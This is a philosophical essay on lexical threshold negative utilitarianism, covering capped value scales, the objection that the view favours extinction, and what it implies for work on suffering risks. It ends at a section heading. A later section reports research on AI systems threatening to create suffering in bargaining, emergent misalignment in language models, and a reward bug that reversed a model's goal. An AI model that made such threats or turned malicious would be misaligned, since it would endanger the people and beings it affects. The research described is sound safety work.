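In Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill ask how many of the futures open to humanity would come close to the best. They give extinction a value of 0 and the best feasible future, at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, a value of 1. Any other future has value *p* if it is exactly as good as a gamble with probability *p* of the best feasible future and extinction otherwise. A future is "mostly great" if its value is above 0.5.

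A future can miss that standard and still be wonderful. Humanity could in principle affect about 20 billion galaxies, and a total utilitarian would want to use almost all of them. On that view, an ideal civilisation that filled only the Milky Way would have about one 20-billionth of the value of one that filled them all, assuming that nobody else would put the other galaxies to extremely good use. It would fall far short of being mostly great, even though it contained nothing bad.

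The scale also excludes strict lexical views, because Moorhouse and MacAskill assume continuity, though they acknowledge that a reasonable view might violate their assumptions. If the best feasible future contains no threshold suffering, the future in the running case has no place on the scale under the pair model, positive or negative. If even the best feasible future contained such suffering, extinction would be better than it, and the scale would be reversed.

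Among the views that do fit the scale, Moorhouse and MacAskill first consider a cap on the value of the whole universe. The universe is probably so vast that everything humanity could do would be a tiny step along the curve. A smooth curve is almost straight over so short a distance, so in practice this view would resemble one without a cap. A cap on the value of happiness alone can behave very differently. If the rest of the universe already contained 10^40 excellent lives and the cap were a trillion, 10^28 more would add almost nothing, while one tortured life would still count as minus a billion. The future in the running case would then make the universe worse because so many happy people already live in galaxies we can never reach.

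The other approach is to cap the difference that humanity makes, regardless of what exists elsewhere. Moorhouse and MacAskill see a major problem with this too, because such a view can favour one option over another even when the second gives the universe as a whole at least as good a chance of reaching any given level of value.

### One star among 10^22

Setting that problem aside, suppose we count goods and bads separately, with the same cap on each. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion people at any time, all free and wonderfully happy, most or all living around our Sun. Many people would call this mostly great, so suppose it is at least halfway to the cap on goods. Then an equal amount of bads is at least halfway to the cap on bads.

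Now suppose humanity spreads to all 10^22 stars it could reach and produces bads at only one of them. The same share of the world's wealth today, about $400 trillion, would be four millionths of a cent. The goods are close to their cap, but the bads at that one star subtract about half of the maximum value that goods can add, so the future isn't mostly great.

On the running case's figures, a hundred people being tortured at any given time would be as bad as a hundred billion excellent lives are good. If each of the 10^22 stars supported a hundred billion people, those hundred victims would be one person in 10^31.

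But saying that a future is not mostly great is a much weaker claim than saying that it is worse than nothing. Suppose *x* star systems full of goods have a value of *x* / (*x* + 1), and *x* star systems full of bads have a value of −*x* / (*x* + 1). If one star system out of 10^22 is full of bads and the rest are full of goods, the total is just under 0.5. With ten bad systems it is about 0.09, and with a thousand it is about 0.001. It stays above zero until there are as many bad systems as good ones. This is true of any rising curve, as long as it is the same for goods and bads. Someone who counts them in this way will therefore always agree with a total utilitarian about whether a future is better than nothing.

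The result changes if bads have no cap. Moorhouse and MacAskill find uncapped bads plausible, because it seems one could always make a dystopia twice as bad by making it much bigger or its suffering worse. They say a tiny share of bads can then outweigh any utopia. For example, if each star's worth of bads counts as −1, one bad star cancels the most that any number of good stars could add, and two make the future about as far below extinction as the best future is above it.

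This view comes close to LTNU, although it needs a cap on happiness and gives torture no special importance. The cap makes the future worse than nothing only because it applies to happiness and not to suffering. A critic who rejects LTNU because the suffering of a few victims shouldn't make a future with a galaxy of happy people bad overall has the same reason to reject this view.

Capping the bads lets a small amount of good outweigh any amount of added suffering in a world that is already terrible. Suppose a million star systems contain only bads. On the curve above, their value is already within about a millionth of the lowest possible, so further suffering could lower it by no more than that. Adding a thousandth of a common-sense utopia, or a hundred million happy people alive at any one time, would raise the total by about a thousandth, which is more than any number of new victims could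 lower it. Moorhouse and MacAskill think this result is totally wrong, and conclude that separate counting with no meaningful limit on bads is perhaps the least implausible capped view.

### Subtracting the bads first

One can also subtract bads from goods before applying the cap. If *g* is the amount of goods and *b* the amount of bads, this joint counting gives *v*(*g* − *b*), while separate counting gives *v*(*g*) + *v*(−*b*). For example, suppose 10^22 star systems contain nine times as much good as bad. The surplus is still vast, so joint counting puts the future's value close to the upper cap. Separate counting with equal caps puts it close to zero, because the goods and the bads are both near their caps and almost cancel.

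The main advantage of joint counting is that a mostly great future could contain a significant share of bads. For this reason, Moorhouse and MacAskill think it is probably the only capped approach on which such a future would be easy to reach. Joint counting also avoids the reversal with the planets, because if one planet contains more good than bad, so do a billion planets exactly like it.

However, joint counting can make a tiny change matter enormously, a problem Moorhouse and MacAskill call scale tipping. Suppose the bads in a million galaxies exactly cancel the goods in several million others, so that the surplus is zero and the whole future is exactly as good as extinction. Adding one common-sense utopia around a single star would then create a large enough surplus to make the whole future mostly great. On the figures used here, having a hundred fewer people being tortured at any given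 time, across all those galaxies, would have the same effect. It is hard to believe that so small a difference could separate a future no better than extinction from one of the best.

Joint counting also has trouble with very bad worlds. If there is a limit to how bad a world can be, joint counting may favour taking a coin toss between adding any amount of further suffering and adding just enough good to cancel the existing suffering. If there is no limit, a small chance of a terrible future could outweigh a much larger chance of a near-best one, which may make extinction look preferable.

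The economist Yew-Kwang Ng proposed a view that avoids scale tipping. It multiplies average wellbeing by a number that rises with population size but levels off. Adding one more star's worth of happy lives to millions of galaxies barely changes the average or the population, so it barely changes the result. In the running case, the average is almost exactly that of an excellent life, so the future is much better than no future. But like average utilitarianism, this view violates separability.

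### Many kinds of happiness

In the Forethought draft *The Saturation View* (2026), MacAskill proposes capping the total value that each kind of experience can add. The first few experiences of a kind add nearly their full value, but near-copies eventually add less and less. On this view, a future with many kinds of excellent experience is better than one that endlessly repeats the best kind.

By default, the proposal counts goods and bads separately and treats them symmetrically, so the badness of suffering is capped too. This is surprising because MacAskill and Moorhouse had argued that any meaningful lower limit on value is implausible. MacAskill admits that the implications for some very bad worlds are hard to accept, but he thinks similar implications are unavoidable for any view that doesn't let tiny chances of enormous value dominate everything else.

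Whether the future in the running case is good would depend on how varied its 10^28 excellent lives are. If they contain a huge range of experiences, one person's torture would reduce the future's value very little. If they are all copies of one life, they might add so little value that a few victims with very different kinds of suffering would outweigh them all, even though the total amount of happiness could be the same in both cases. The implication for victims whose suffering is alike is more troubling. Once there were enough of them, another would hardly make the world worse, although torture is no easier to bear when someone else has already suffered in the same way.

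### Uncertainty between the views

Someone unsure which of these views is right can't simply average a future's value across them, because there is no agreed way to compare their units of value. Moorhouse and MacAskill illustrate this with three views, each with a one-third chance of being right. The first has no caps, the second caps both goods and bads, and the third caps only goods. If extinction is worth 0 and the best feasible future is worth 1 on all three, the worst feasible future might be worth −1 on the first two and −10,000 on the third.

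One gamble has a 70 percent chance of a near-best future, a 20 percent chance of extinction and a 10 percent chance of dystopia. If we treat the near-best future as the best feasible one and the dystopia as the worst, the gamble's average value is about −333, almost entirely because of the third view. A safer option, with a 90 percent chance of common-sense utopia and a 5 percent chance each of a near-best future and extinction, has an average value of about 0.5. But if we compare the views' units by asking where pairs of views agree, as Moorhouse and MacAskill do in another calculation, the gamble looks far better than the safer option.

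LTNU doesn't fit into an average of this kind because it doesn't assign a single number to the future in the running case. If we average pairs instead, even a tiny probability that LTNU is correct would outweigh any gain in happiness, just as a tiny probability of torture does. Anyone who thinks LTNU might be true but doesn't want it to decide everything needs another way to limit its influence.

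## Whether the view makes extinction preferable

If nearly every vast future is worse than no future, it seems that anyone who accepts LTNU must regard human extinction as an improvement. Critics treat this as a reason to reject the view. Their argument has four steps:

1. Any long future will almost certainly contain threshold suffering.
2. No amount of happiness offsets threshold suffering.
3. So an empty future would be better than a long one.
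4. That is absurd, so LTNU is false.

Critics may find it absurd that a world with nobody in it is better than one where nearly everyone flourishes, or that anyone ought to bring the empty world about. The view implies the second claim only with a further premise about how people should act, so a reply to the second objection may not answer the first.

### From Smart's ruler to Crisp's asteroid

R. N. Smart (1958), in *Negative Utilitarianism*, imagined a ruler who could end all human life instantly and painlessly. Everyone alive would otherwise suffer at least a little before dying, so this would reduce suffering. If morality consisted only of minimising suffering, the ruler would have a duty to do it. Smart thought killing everyone would plainly be wicked, and noted that a utilitarian can explain why by citing the happiness in the lives destroyed.

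Smart foresaw the reply that Popper also recommended tolerance and resistance to tyranny, which a "benevolent world-exploder" would presumably violate. He answered that these principles depend on consequences. Tyranny leads to misery in the long run, but no misery could follow the destruction of the world. His brother, J. J. C. Smart, in *Negative utilitarianism* (1989), thought it uncharitable to read Popper as a negative utilitarian in this sense.

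*The world destruction argument* (Knutsson 2019) recounts that the Swedish philosopher Ingemar Hedenius had already raised the objection against his own theory in 1955. Hedenius held that there are evils no goods can counterbalance, so his theory was closer to LTNU than the one Smart attacked. Smart's argument requires only toothache and ordinary illness. Happiness can offset these on LTNU, so critics who use the argument against LTNU have to show that the future will contain something far worse.

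The philosopher Roger Crisp treats the matter as an open question. *Would extinction be so bad?* (Crisp 2021) asks whether you should deflect an asteroid that would remove any possibility of life on Earth. Using a test from the philosopher C. I. Lewis, Crisp asks readers to imagine living through every painful and pleasant experience that will occur if the asteroid misses. He says he wouldn't jump at the opportunity. Because so many experiences are hard to grasp, he then narrows the choice to immediate extinction or an hour of torture by electric shock followed by some period of pleasure and other goods. He thinks it is "not unreasonable" to hold that no amount of good can counterbalance that hour. If that view is correct, he says, it suggests that the best outcome is for the asteroid to hit.

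Crisp says only that extinction might be good and that the question deserves much more attention. In his longer paper, *Pessimism about the Future*, he defends pessimism, the view that the asteroid's impact would be good overall as far as the Earth is concerned. He argues that pessimism is at least as reasonable as optimism or suspending judgement, but says he is not arguing that it is true. He also allows that some experience might be so good that it outweighs any amount of suffering. Optimism based on such an experience would be no less reasonable than his pessimism, though he is inclined to find it less plausible. Someone who accepts LTNU therefore claims more than Crisp does.

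Setting the threshold as low as an hour of torture makes the first step of the argument almost undeniable but the second harder to accept. Crisp considers someone who can live happily for as long as they like, except for 3,600 seconds of agony scattered far apart. Choosing immediate death over that life looks like a mistake, even though the seconds add up to an hour. Crisp replies that if the hour is beyond compensation, the scattered seconds are too, and that people who disagree are judging each second by itself. He adds that we can grasp the dread involved in torture only by imagining a longer stretch of it. Someone who thinks dread needs time to build could accept the threshold for an unbroken hour and reject it for the scattered seconds.

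### Futures without threshold suffering

Mogensen mentions versions of LTNU with a threshold so extreme that perhaps no life will ever cross it. A defender of LTNU who adopts one of these can deny that threshold suffering is nearly certain, though Mogensen concedes that they may be mere theoretical curiosities.

Such versions also depend on a rule about risk, because on the pair model even a tiny chance of one victim makes a long future worse than an empty one. Mogensen asks only that we be unsure enough that extinction is not better under the right way of applying LTNU to risk, whatever that is. Every rule considered so far has serious problems, so his reply is incomplete.

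Threshold suffering might also be absent because people had learned to prevent it. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Does Suffering-Focused Ethics Valorize the Void?* points out that someone who gives extreme suffering lexical priority can prefer a utopia of happiness to an empty world, provided that the utopia contains no extreme suffering. If it did, that person might well prefer the empty world. So on LTNU an empty world is not the ideal. But this doesn't help with the running case, which most people would call a utopia with one terrible flaw.

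### Other bads

LTNU leaves open how torture compares with murder and other bad things. In the Center for Reducing Suffering's reply to Mogensen, Vinding uses this to question whether extinction would be better. If killing, violations of rights or frustrated preferences were comparable in badness to tortured lives, it would matter how humanity ended. None of these would have to happen if everyone freely chose not to have children, whereas a violent end would involve them on an enormous scale.

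Adding these bads to the ranking helps only to a limited extent, because a long future contains them too. Everyone alive today will die in either case, so if death itself is bad, a longer history has more of it. If the relevant bad is murder, a future in which one person in 10^18 was murdered would contain ten billion murders among 10^28 people, more than the number of people alive now. Even a violent end would then rank above a future of that size, unless later generations were almost perfectly peaceful. Vinding presents the combination as an option for people who are optimistic about humanity's ability to prevent suffering and other bads.

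In *Exit Duty Generator*, Häyry (2023) replaces the usual focus on suffering with a theory of value based on needs, so that negative utilitarianism no longer requires an end to all sentient life. Someone who wants to keep the focus on suffering can instead look for a rule about what people may do.

### Ranking outcomes and permitting acts

Someone can rank an empty future above the running case and still hold that nobody may bring the empty future about. Similarly, most people agree that five deaths are worse than one but think that a doctor must not kill one patient to save five. Mogensen's version of LTNU is compatible with this position, and he cites work by Samuel Scheffler and Johann Frick on other reasons to conserve humanity. The Center for Reducing Suffering names Mayerfeld and the philosopher Clark Wolf as writers who give suffering special weight and also hold values that would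 rule out destroying the world.

This answers the charge that LTNU requires an atrocity, but only for people who reject consequentialism, and Ord's definition of LTNU includes consequentialism.

A ban on killing also doesn't settle whether people may let others die. In Crisp's example, someone can allow extinction by leaving the asteroid alone. Many people believe that we owe special concern to those close to us and may favour our own interests. Crisp argues that they could still reasonably think we must sometimes sacrifice those interests to prevent strangers from suffering harms that no good can counterbalance. He adds that justice may favour the innocent people who would otherwise suffer. But most of the eight billion people already alive would want someone to deflect the asteroid. On most views that include duties to particular people, a person who could easily save them and chose not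 to would wrong them. Crisp gives a reason to think that this duty conflicts with a duty to prevent extreme suffering, but no reason to think that the second duty is stronger.

Now suppose that nobody can deflect the asteroid, so nobody does anything wrong. Most people would still regard the loss of a flourishing future as terrible. Someone who accepts LTNU has to say that, as far as future lives are concerned, it is better that the asteroid hit. Rules about how people should act don't make that easier to believe, and Mogensen expects that many people will still find it unacceptable.

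Like Vinding, Crisp suspects that such reactions partly reflect status quo bias. He asks us to imagine that we can prevent a new world with many billions of lives of excruciating suffering and many billions of very good ones. Anyone reluctant to let that world begin may become less sure that ours should continue. However, his example has similar numbers of terrible and excellent lives, so even a total utilitarian might refuse to let that world begin. If it would instead have 10^28 excellent lives and one of torture, far more people would probably let it begin, and attachment to the status quo couldn't explain their choice.

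### Knutsson's parallel

Some people reject negative utilitarianism because of Smart's objection and adopt total utilitarianism, in the consequentialist form that Knutsson calls traditional utilitarianism. Knutsson argues that this doesn't help, because traditional utilitarianism faces a similar objection. Suppose the well-being in humanity's future would add up to 10^28, and that painlessly killing everyone and replacing them with happier beings would raise the total to 10^28 + 1, even after counting everything that the people killed would lose. Traditional utilitarianism implies that the killing would be right. It also implies that killing everyone in a paradise without any suffering would be right if a slightly happier paradise could replace it.

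The philosopher Dale Jamieson described this "Replacement Argument" in 1984 as one reason many philosophers had rejected total utilitarianism. Knutsson says academic writers have barely mentioned it since, though they still cite Smart's objection.

A traditional utilitarian has to approve of the killing, and a negative utilitarian doesn't, when the replacements would suffer more than the original population but have enough extra happiness to raise the total. LTNU combined with consequentialism is open to both objections. It rules out any replacement that adds a victim of threshold suffering, but if threshold suffering stays the same, it favours the happier population, as traditional utilitarianism does.

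Knutsson goes further and finds the utilitarian implication more objectionable. He argues that killing to prevent something worse is one of the least objectionable kinds of killing, as when someone puts down a suffering animal or a police officer shoots a person who is about to attack the public. Creating happier beings seems a much poorer excuse for killing. But his examples don't fit the running case well. The animal is killed to end its own suffering, and the person the officer shoots is the attacker, while the people who would die to prevent one future life of torture are neither the victim nor the torturer.

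The best answer to Knutsson's parallel is to remove the killing from both cases. In the replacement case, one population would then gradually give way to a happier one over many generations, with nobody dying early. The utilitarian philosopher Torbjörn Tännsjö welcomes the prospect of wiser and happier beings taking our place, and even people who don't share his enthusiasm can see how the result might be better. The killing accounts for most of what seems wrong in this case, so someone who accepts the utilitarian ranking can avoid the problem by adding a rule against killing. But removing the killing from the objection to LTNU still leaves the claim that a world with nobody in it is better than one with 10^28 excellent lives and one life of torture.

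Knutsson sets that claim aside because he is asking about killing, not about whether negative utilitarians give suffering too much weight. His argument about killing is strong. A traditional utilitarian who cites Smart's ruler against negative utilitarians has to explain why the replacement case is less troubling, though a critic who objects to the ranking itself does not.

Lexical threshold negative utilitarianism (LTNU) sometimes ranks an empty future first, but that alone is not an objection to it. If the only alternative were a thousand people enduring torture forever, with no happiness anywhere, almost everyone would prefer that nobody exist. Traditional utilitarians also prefer an empty future to any future whose total wellbeing is negative. They disagree with defenders of LTNU about how good a future can be and still be worse than an empty one.

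### What would exist instead

If humans went extinct, wild animals would remain, perhaps in greater numbers, and nobody would be left to reduce their suffering. Even if all sentient life on Earth disappeared, it could evolve again. Another civilisation might settle the parts of space that humanity would have reached. Knutsson considers it an open question whether a successor that evolved on Earth would cause more suffering than we would. If AI systems replaced humanity, they might expand far beyond Earth and create vastly more sentient beings. But if humanity survives, it might itself spread suffering through space.

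For this reason, Vinding distinguishes temporary extinction from permanent extinction. For someone who expects humanity to abolish suffering soon, an extinction followed by hundreds of millions of years of animal suffering on many planets would be much worse, by LTNU's own standards, than humanity's survival.

On the pair model, the comparison depends on the expected number of victims with and without humanity. Suppose there would be 10^17 victims if humanity survived. If humanity died out, there would be a one in ten chance that another civilisation of the same size would replace it. If that civilisation had twenty times our rate of torture, the expected number of victims would be 2 × 10^17, so extinction would make things worse. If it had five times our rate, the expected number would be 5 × 10^16, so extinction would make things better, leaving animals aside. Nobody knows any of these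 figures, so LTNU doesn't clearly imply that human extinction would be better or worse in the actual world. Someone who accepts LTNU may want to protect humanity because people could prevent suffering.

Critics can restore the objection by adding an assumption. Crisp does this in his longer paper, where he supposes that the asteroid's impact releases gases that make it impossible for sentient life to evolve again. Even then, he notes that his conclusion concerns only the Earth and that other planets very probably contain large numbers of sentient beings.

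### Reasons not to act on the ranking

Defenders of the threshold say that no person or group can end all sentience and prevent its return, so nobody faces the choice the objection describes. They also offer reasons against acting on the ranking that would apply even if somebody did face that choice.

Moral uncertainty is one reason not to prefer extinction, since nobody should be certain that LTNU is true, and many other views imply that losing a flourishing future would be a catastrophe. But defenders who think avoiding any chance of torture takes priority over happiness still need a way to keep a small chance that LTNU is true from overriding all those other views.

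Cooperation is a more robust reason not to pursue extinction. Most people want humanity to continue, including most of those whose help is needed to prevent extreme suffering. Knutsson thinks both negative and traditional utilitarians have strong tactical reasons to accommodate what others want. He also describes a more speculative argument, in which our choices are evidence about what similar agents do elsewhere in a very large universe. If so, someone who overrides everyone else's values when they get the chance should expect more of those agents to do the same, often for goals that the person would hate. Both sides could do better with a compromise in which humanity survives and works much harder to prevent the worst suffering.

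Extinction would also be irreversible, whereas people who survive can change their minds about LTNU. This favours waiting, although waiting has a downside on LTNU, because nobody can undo the torture that happens in the meantime.

Irreversible choices are especially dangerous when one person can make them for everyone. Suppose ten people independently consider a drastic act that any of them could carry out alone. The act would in fact be harmful, and each person has a 10 percent chance of wrongly judging it to be for the best. The chance that at least one makes this mistake is about 65 percent. With fifty people, it is over 99 percent. Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse. To avoid it, people should not act alone on such a judgement, however confident they are, unless there is broad agreement among those who have considered it carefully, and there is no such agreement about LTNU.

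For a consequentialist, all these reasons limit the practical effect of the ranking without changing what would be right in other circumstances. Knutsson makes a similar point about utilitarians who say that people get the best results by internalising firm rules against killing. Even if that is true, their view still implies that killing everyone would be right in any case where it had the best results. These reasons therefore won't satisfy a critic who thinks killing everyone could never be right. Someone who accepts LTNU but rejects consequentialism can agree with the critic that the act is always wrong, without resting the prohibition on uncertainty or the risk of error.

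The objection to the ranking remains even when nobody does anything wrong. Suppose the last generation of humans are the only sentient beings anywhere, and no others will ever evolve. They all freely decide not to have children, so nobody kills anyone or overrides anyone's values. If they had decided otherwise, the future in the running case would have followed. Minimalists can say that nothing of value was lost, since nobody exists to miss the happiness. Someone who accepts LTNU can't say that, because on their view 10^28 excellent lives would have been an immense good. They have to say that losing those lives was better than letting one person live a life of torture.

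## What the threshold changes in work on s-risks

The choice between the future in the running case and an empty one is hypothetical, but people do decide how to spend money and careers on the long-term future, and some work on s-risks, or "suffering risks". Someone who accepts a lexical threshold has an obvious reason to join them. Many people who reject a threshold support the same work, so identifying the decisions that a threshold would change takes some care.

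### Scale and severity

The Center on Long-Term Risk, a British charity that studies s-risks, defines them in *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016) as risks of events that would cause "suffering in cosmically significant amounts". An amount is significant if it is large compared with all the future suffering that we should expect and could influence. An earlier wording, quoted in the *S-risk FAQ*, instead required the suffering to vastly exceed all the suffering that has existed on Earth so far.

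Measuring s-risks relative to expected suffering has an odd result. Suppose we expect 10^17 future victims of lifelong torture. An event that added a billion more would raise the total by one part in a hundred million, so it would hardly count as an s-risk, though it would be worse than any atrocity in history. If people then reduced the expected number to a million, the same event would become an s-risk.

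Some definitions also require the suffering to be severe. Center on Long-Term Risk's *S-risks* (2017), a talk, classifies risks by how many individuals they affect and how bad the outcome is for each. An s-risk has to score high on both, with suffering about as severe as that of factory-farmed animals. The career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours notes in its guide *S-risks* that people often reserve the term for outcomes worse than human extinction.

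If a definition of s-risks requires suffering on an enormous scale, one victim isn't enough. The 2017 talk describes an episode of the TV series *Black Mirror* in which a man forces a digital copy of a human mind to obey him by speeding up time for her, so that she endures months of solitary confinement while he waits a few seconds. The talk points out that this isn't an s-risk. But if her suffering passes the lexical threshold, LTNU ranks any future containing it below no future at all.

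A future can also count as a serious s-risk even though LTNU rates it as good. In *Review of the book*, a discussion of Tobias Baumann's *Avoiding the Worst*, Rozas (2023) imagines people spreading through the universe and living amazing lives, except for a few minutes of very mild discomfort each. This would count as a serious s-risk because Baumann defines s-risks by total suffering, but on LTNU the happiness easily offsets the discomfort.

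| Future with 10^28 people | Astronomical total suffering? | Severe suffering on that scale? | Evaluative veto? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One life of torture, the rest excellent | No | No | Yes |
| Excellent lives with a few minutes of discomfort each | Yes | No | No |
| Mild misery throughout every life | Yes | No | No |
| 10^18 lives of torture, the rest excellent | Yes | Yes | Yes |

LTNU still ranks the third future below no future, because the third future contains no happiness to offset its misery. Adding enough excellent lives would make it good, but no number of them could make the first or fourth future good.

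The threshold also affects how s-risks relate to existential risks, which are risks of extinction or of permanently and drastically curtailing humanity's potential. The Center on Long-Term Risk imagines an event that creates 10^25 unhappy beings in a future with 10^35 happy ones, and calls it an s-risk but not an existential risk. This classification seems right if the happiness offsets the suffering. But if the 10^25 beings suffer past the threshold, LTNU implies that extinction would have been better, and it is hard to say that such a future fulfils humanity's potential.

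### Conflict, cruelty and error

DiGiovanni's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* sorts s-risks by cause. Someone may intend the suffering, it may be a side effect of pursuing another goal, or it may occur naturally, as among wild animals. AI could make the first two kinds much larger, because AI systems might control vast resources, copy themselves and keep the same goals for a very long time.

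According to Taylor's *Measurement Research Agenda*, the Center on Long-Term Risk worries mainly about AI systems deliberately creating suffering during conflicts with each other. None of the systems would have to want suffering for its own sake, because one that doesn't care about suffering can threaten to create it unless a system that does care gives it what it wants.

Even systems that would both prefer a settlement might fail to reach one. *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* gives the example of two AI systems that each commit a successor to demanding 60 percent of a resource. If each commits before it can check what the other has done, they are stuck with demands that add up to 120 percent.

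DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* proposes changing how such systems bargain so that every party is better off, whatever strategies they began with. One method is to give a system a surrogate goal, for example by training it to care as much about preventing some harmless event as about preventing torture. An opponent could then get the same concessions by threatening to cause the harmless event, and nobody would suffer if it carried out the threat.

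Surrogate goals would be especially valuable for an AI system that followed the pair model. An opponent could demand any amount of happiness from it by threatening to torture one person. A system that valued preventing a life of torture as much as a trillion excellent lives would at least limit what it gave up. Either system might do better by committing never to give in, since concessions encourage further threats, but someone might still carry out a threat.

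The proposal only works if the parties adopt it, and DiGiovanni warns that AI systems or the people supervising them may make commitments that rule it out before they can do so. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* (2025) says that the charity has begun drafting policies for AI companies meant to prevent such commitments, and plans to turn them into specific requests in 2026.

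A human ruler could also use AI to cause extreme suffering. 80,000 Hours suggests that AI and better surveillance could help a dictatorship last forever, and asks what would happen if that dictatorship then settled space. DiGiovanni notes that sadism tends to accompany psychopathy, narcissism and a willingness to manipulate others, so people who enjoy cruelty may be unusually good at gaining power. The ruler might instead be a fanatic who believes that wrongdoers deserve to suffer. Many people believe this to some degree, and a regime that took this belief to extremes could punish its enemies for as long as it could keep them alive. Such suffering seems especially likely to pass the threshold, because the ruler would be trying to make it severe.

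AI systems might develop cruel tendencies themselves. Researchers have found that training a language model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour can make it malicious in general, a phenomenon called emergent misalignment. The Center on Long-Term Risk helped write the original paper on this, and in 2025 led work on a remedy called inoculation prompting, in which developers explicitly ask for the bad behaviour during training. This makes the model less likely to behave that way when nobody asks. The charity is also studying whether models become spiteful after training on games where one player's gain is another's loss, but has not yet published the results. This research can show how malicious tendencies arise in today's models, but it is much weaker evidence about whether a future system would torture anyone.

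Another danger is an AI system whose developers almost succeed in giving it good values. Most goals a system might have give no weight to suffering, but a system with the goal of preventing suffering might cause it if that goal were reversed. DiGiovanni describes a harmless case at OpenAI, where researchers wanted a language model to avoid text that people rated poorly, but a bug made it produce such text instead.

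### Whether digital minds can suffer

Digital minds could make extreme suffering far more common without anyone being cruel. Forethought expects that if the future contains vast numbers of digital beings, they will probably far outnumber biological ones, and that people might own them and do what they like with them. An AI system might also create suffering minds in pursuit of an unrelated goal. The 2017 talk from the Center on Long-Term Risk describes hypothetical worker programs that learn from pain, as people learn not to touch a hot plate, and hypothetical detailed simulations that contain conscious beings. It also suggests that the first conscious AI systems might be unable to communicate, so people could make them suffer without noticing.

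Nobody knows whether digital minds can suffer. According to the talk, most current views in the philosophy of mind allow for artificial sentience in principle, but DiGiovanni notes that philosophers disagree about whether digital minds could suffer. Even if they could, it might be easy to design them to work with little or no suffering, which would make enormous suffering among digital workers unlikely by default.

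Under LTNU, it also matters whether a program's suffering could pass the threshold. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that a program is conscious, a 20 percent chance that it suffers if it is conscious, and a 1 percent chance that its suffering passes the threshold if it suffers. The overall chance is one in a thousand. If someone runs 10^20 copies, and identical copies have the same experiences, the expected number of victims is 10^17, but there is a 99.9 percent chance that there are none. These probabilities are invented, and nobody can yet estimate the real ones with much confidence.

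Researchers have begun to study the question more rigorously. In 2025 Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, developed a model that combines different theories of consciousness to assess whether AI systems might matter morally. It also produced the first systematic estimate of how many digital minds there might be by 2050. *Digital minds in 2025* reports that a group coordinated by the funder Longview Philanthropy issued the first large call for proposals on AI consciousness and moral status. *Functional emotions and the Pope's encyclical on AI* (2026) describes a further round of funding, particularly for work on introspection, AI systems' ability to observe their own internal states.

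Introspection matters for Tomasik's version of the consent account, on which suffering crosses the threshold if the sufferer would choose to stop. Developers could train a digital worker to choose Continue however much it suffered. All the worker's suffering would then fall below the threshold, which seems wrong if its experience is just like a torture victim's. An account based on intensity avoids this problem, but researchers would have to measure the intensity of feelings in a mind very unlike ours.

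### Survival, better lives and prevention

People also disagree about how likely s-risks are. 80,000 Hours guesses that they are much less likely than human extinction, which is partly why it gives them lower priority. The 2017 talk from the Center on Long-Term Risk argues that s-risks are not much less likely than extinction caused by AI.

Some of this disagreement may come from definitions. 80,000 Hours thinks the future will very likely contain some suffering, possibly on a very large scale, but its low estimate applies only to outcomes worse than extinction. On LTNU, almost every vast future is worse than extinction, so anyone who estimates the chance of such outcomes must already have a view about whether good things can offset extreme suffering.

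To compare priorities, suppose that if humanity survives there will be 10^28 people. There is a one in a thousand chance of a catastrophe in which 10^18 of them live lives of torture. Otherwise, everyone has an excellent life. (Baumann puts the chance of an s-risk at no less than one in a thousand, Rozas reports.) As before, an excellent life counts as 1 and a life of torture as minus a billion. Three projects cost the same, and each has a one in a million chance of making the difference described:

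- **Survival:** humanity survives when it would otherwise have died out.
- **Better lives:** every excellent life becomes twice as good.
- **Prevention:** the catastrophe doesn't happen when it otherwise would have.

The table gives the expected effect of each project.

| View | Survival | Better lives | Prevention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total utilitarianism | Gain of 10^22 | Gain of 10^22 | Gain of 10^21 |
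| Suffering weighted a thousandfold | Gain of 9 × 10^21 | Gain of 10^22 | Gain of 10^24 |
| LTNU, on the pair model | A billion more victims | 10^22 more happiness, no change in victims | A trillion fewer victims |

A total utilitarian values either of the first two projects ten times as much as prevention. Someone who uses the thousandfold weight and someone who accepts LTNU both put prevention first and better lives second. They disagree about survival, which is good on the weighted view and bad on LTNU unless whatever would replace humanity is worse.

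A finite weight on suffering can also make survival bad. As the Center on Long-Term Risk explains, preventing extinction is good only if the expected ratio of happiness to suffering exceeds the rate at which one would trade them. Here the ratio is 10,000 to one, so survival becomes bad in expectation once the weight on suffering exceeds 10,000. Some prominent effective altruists told the charity they expected a ratio of about a million to one, which it considers far too high given how little anyone knows about the future. On LTNU, no ratio would be high enough, because happiness cannot make up for the suffering of any of the expected victims.

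In practice, the projects wouldn't be equally difficult. Reducing the chance of the catastrophe by one in a million means removing a thousandth of the risk. If the risk of extinction is 10 percent, reducing it by the same amount means removing only one part in 100,000. But 80,000 Hours estimates that fewer than 50 people work explicitly on s-risks, so there may be good opportunities that nobody has taken. DiGiovanni adds that preventing the worst outcomes from AI may require solving only part of the problem of controlling it. If the same money reduced the risk of catastrophe by ten times as much as it would reduce the risk of extinction, a total utilitarian would value the two projects equally.

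A threshold changes the ranking more clearly when few people suffer. Suppose a fourth project would certainly spare one person a life of torture. Preventing that torture is worth a billion to a total utilitarian and a trillion on the weighted view, far less than the 10^22 from better lives. Someone who accepts LTNU would still prefer to spare the one person. Someone with a finite weight would agree only if they counted suffering more than 10^13 times as heavily as a total utilitarian does. But this disagreement isn't about s-risks, because their definitions exclude the torture of one person.

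A threshold can also make an s-risk less important. Total utilitarians would consider the existence of 10^28 slightly miserable digital minds a disaster. Under LTNU, preventing it would matter less than sparing one person a life of torture. This is another instance of the unwelcome consequence of Claim 2.

In the pair model, going from one victim to none matters exactly as much as going from 10^18 victims to one fewer, so reaching zero has no special importance, even though the evaluative veto means that only a future without victims can be better than none. A 1 percent chance of sparing all the victims in a future with a thousand would spare ten people in expectation, whereas a 1 percent chance of preventing a catastrophe with 10^18 victims would spare 10^16. Someone who accepts LTNU therefore has reason to concentrate on the worst catastrophes, even if a future without victims is unattainable.

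### Work that all three views support

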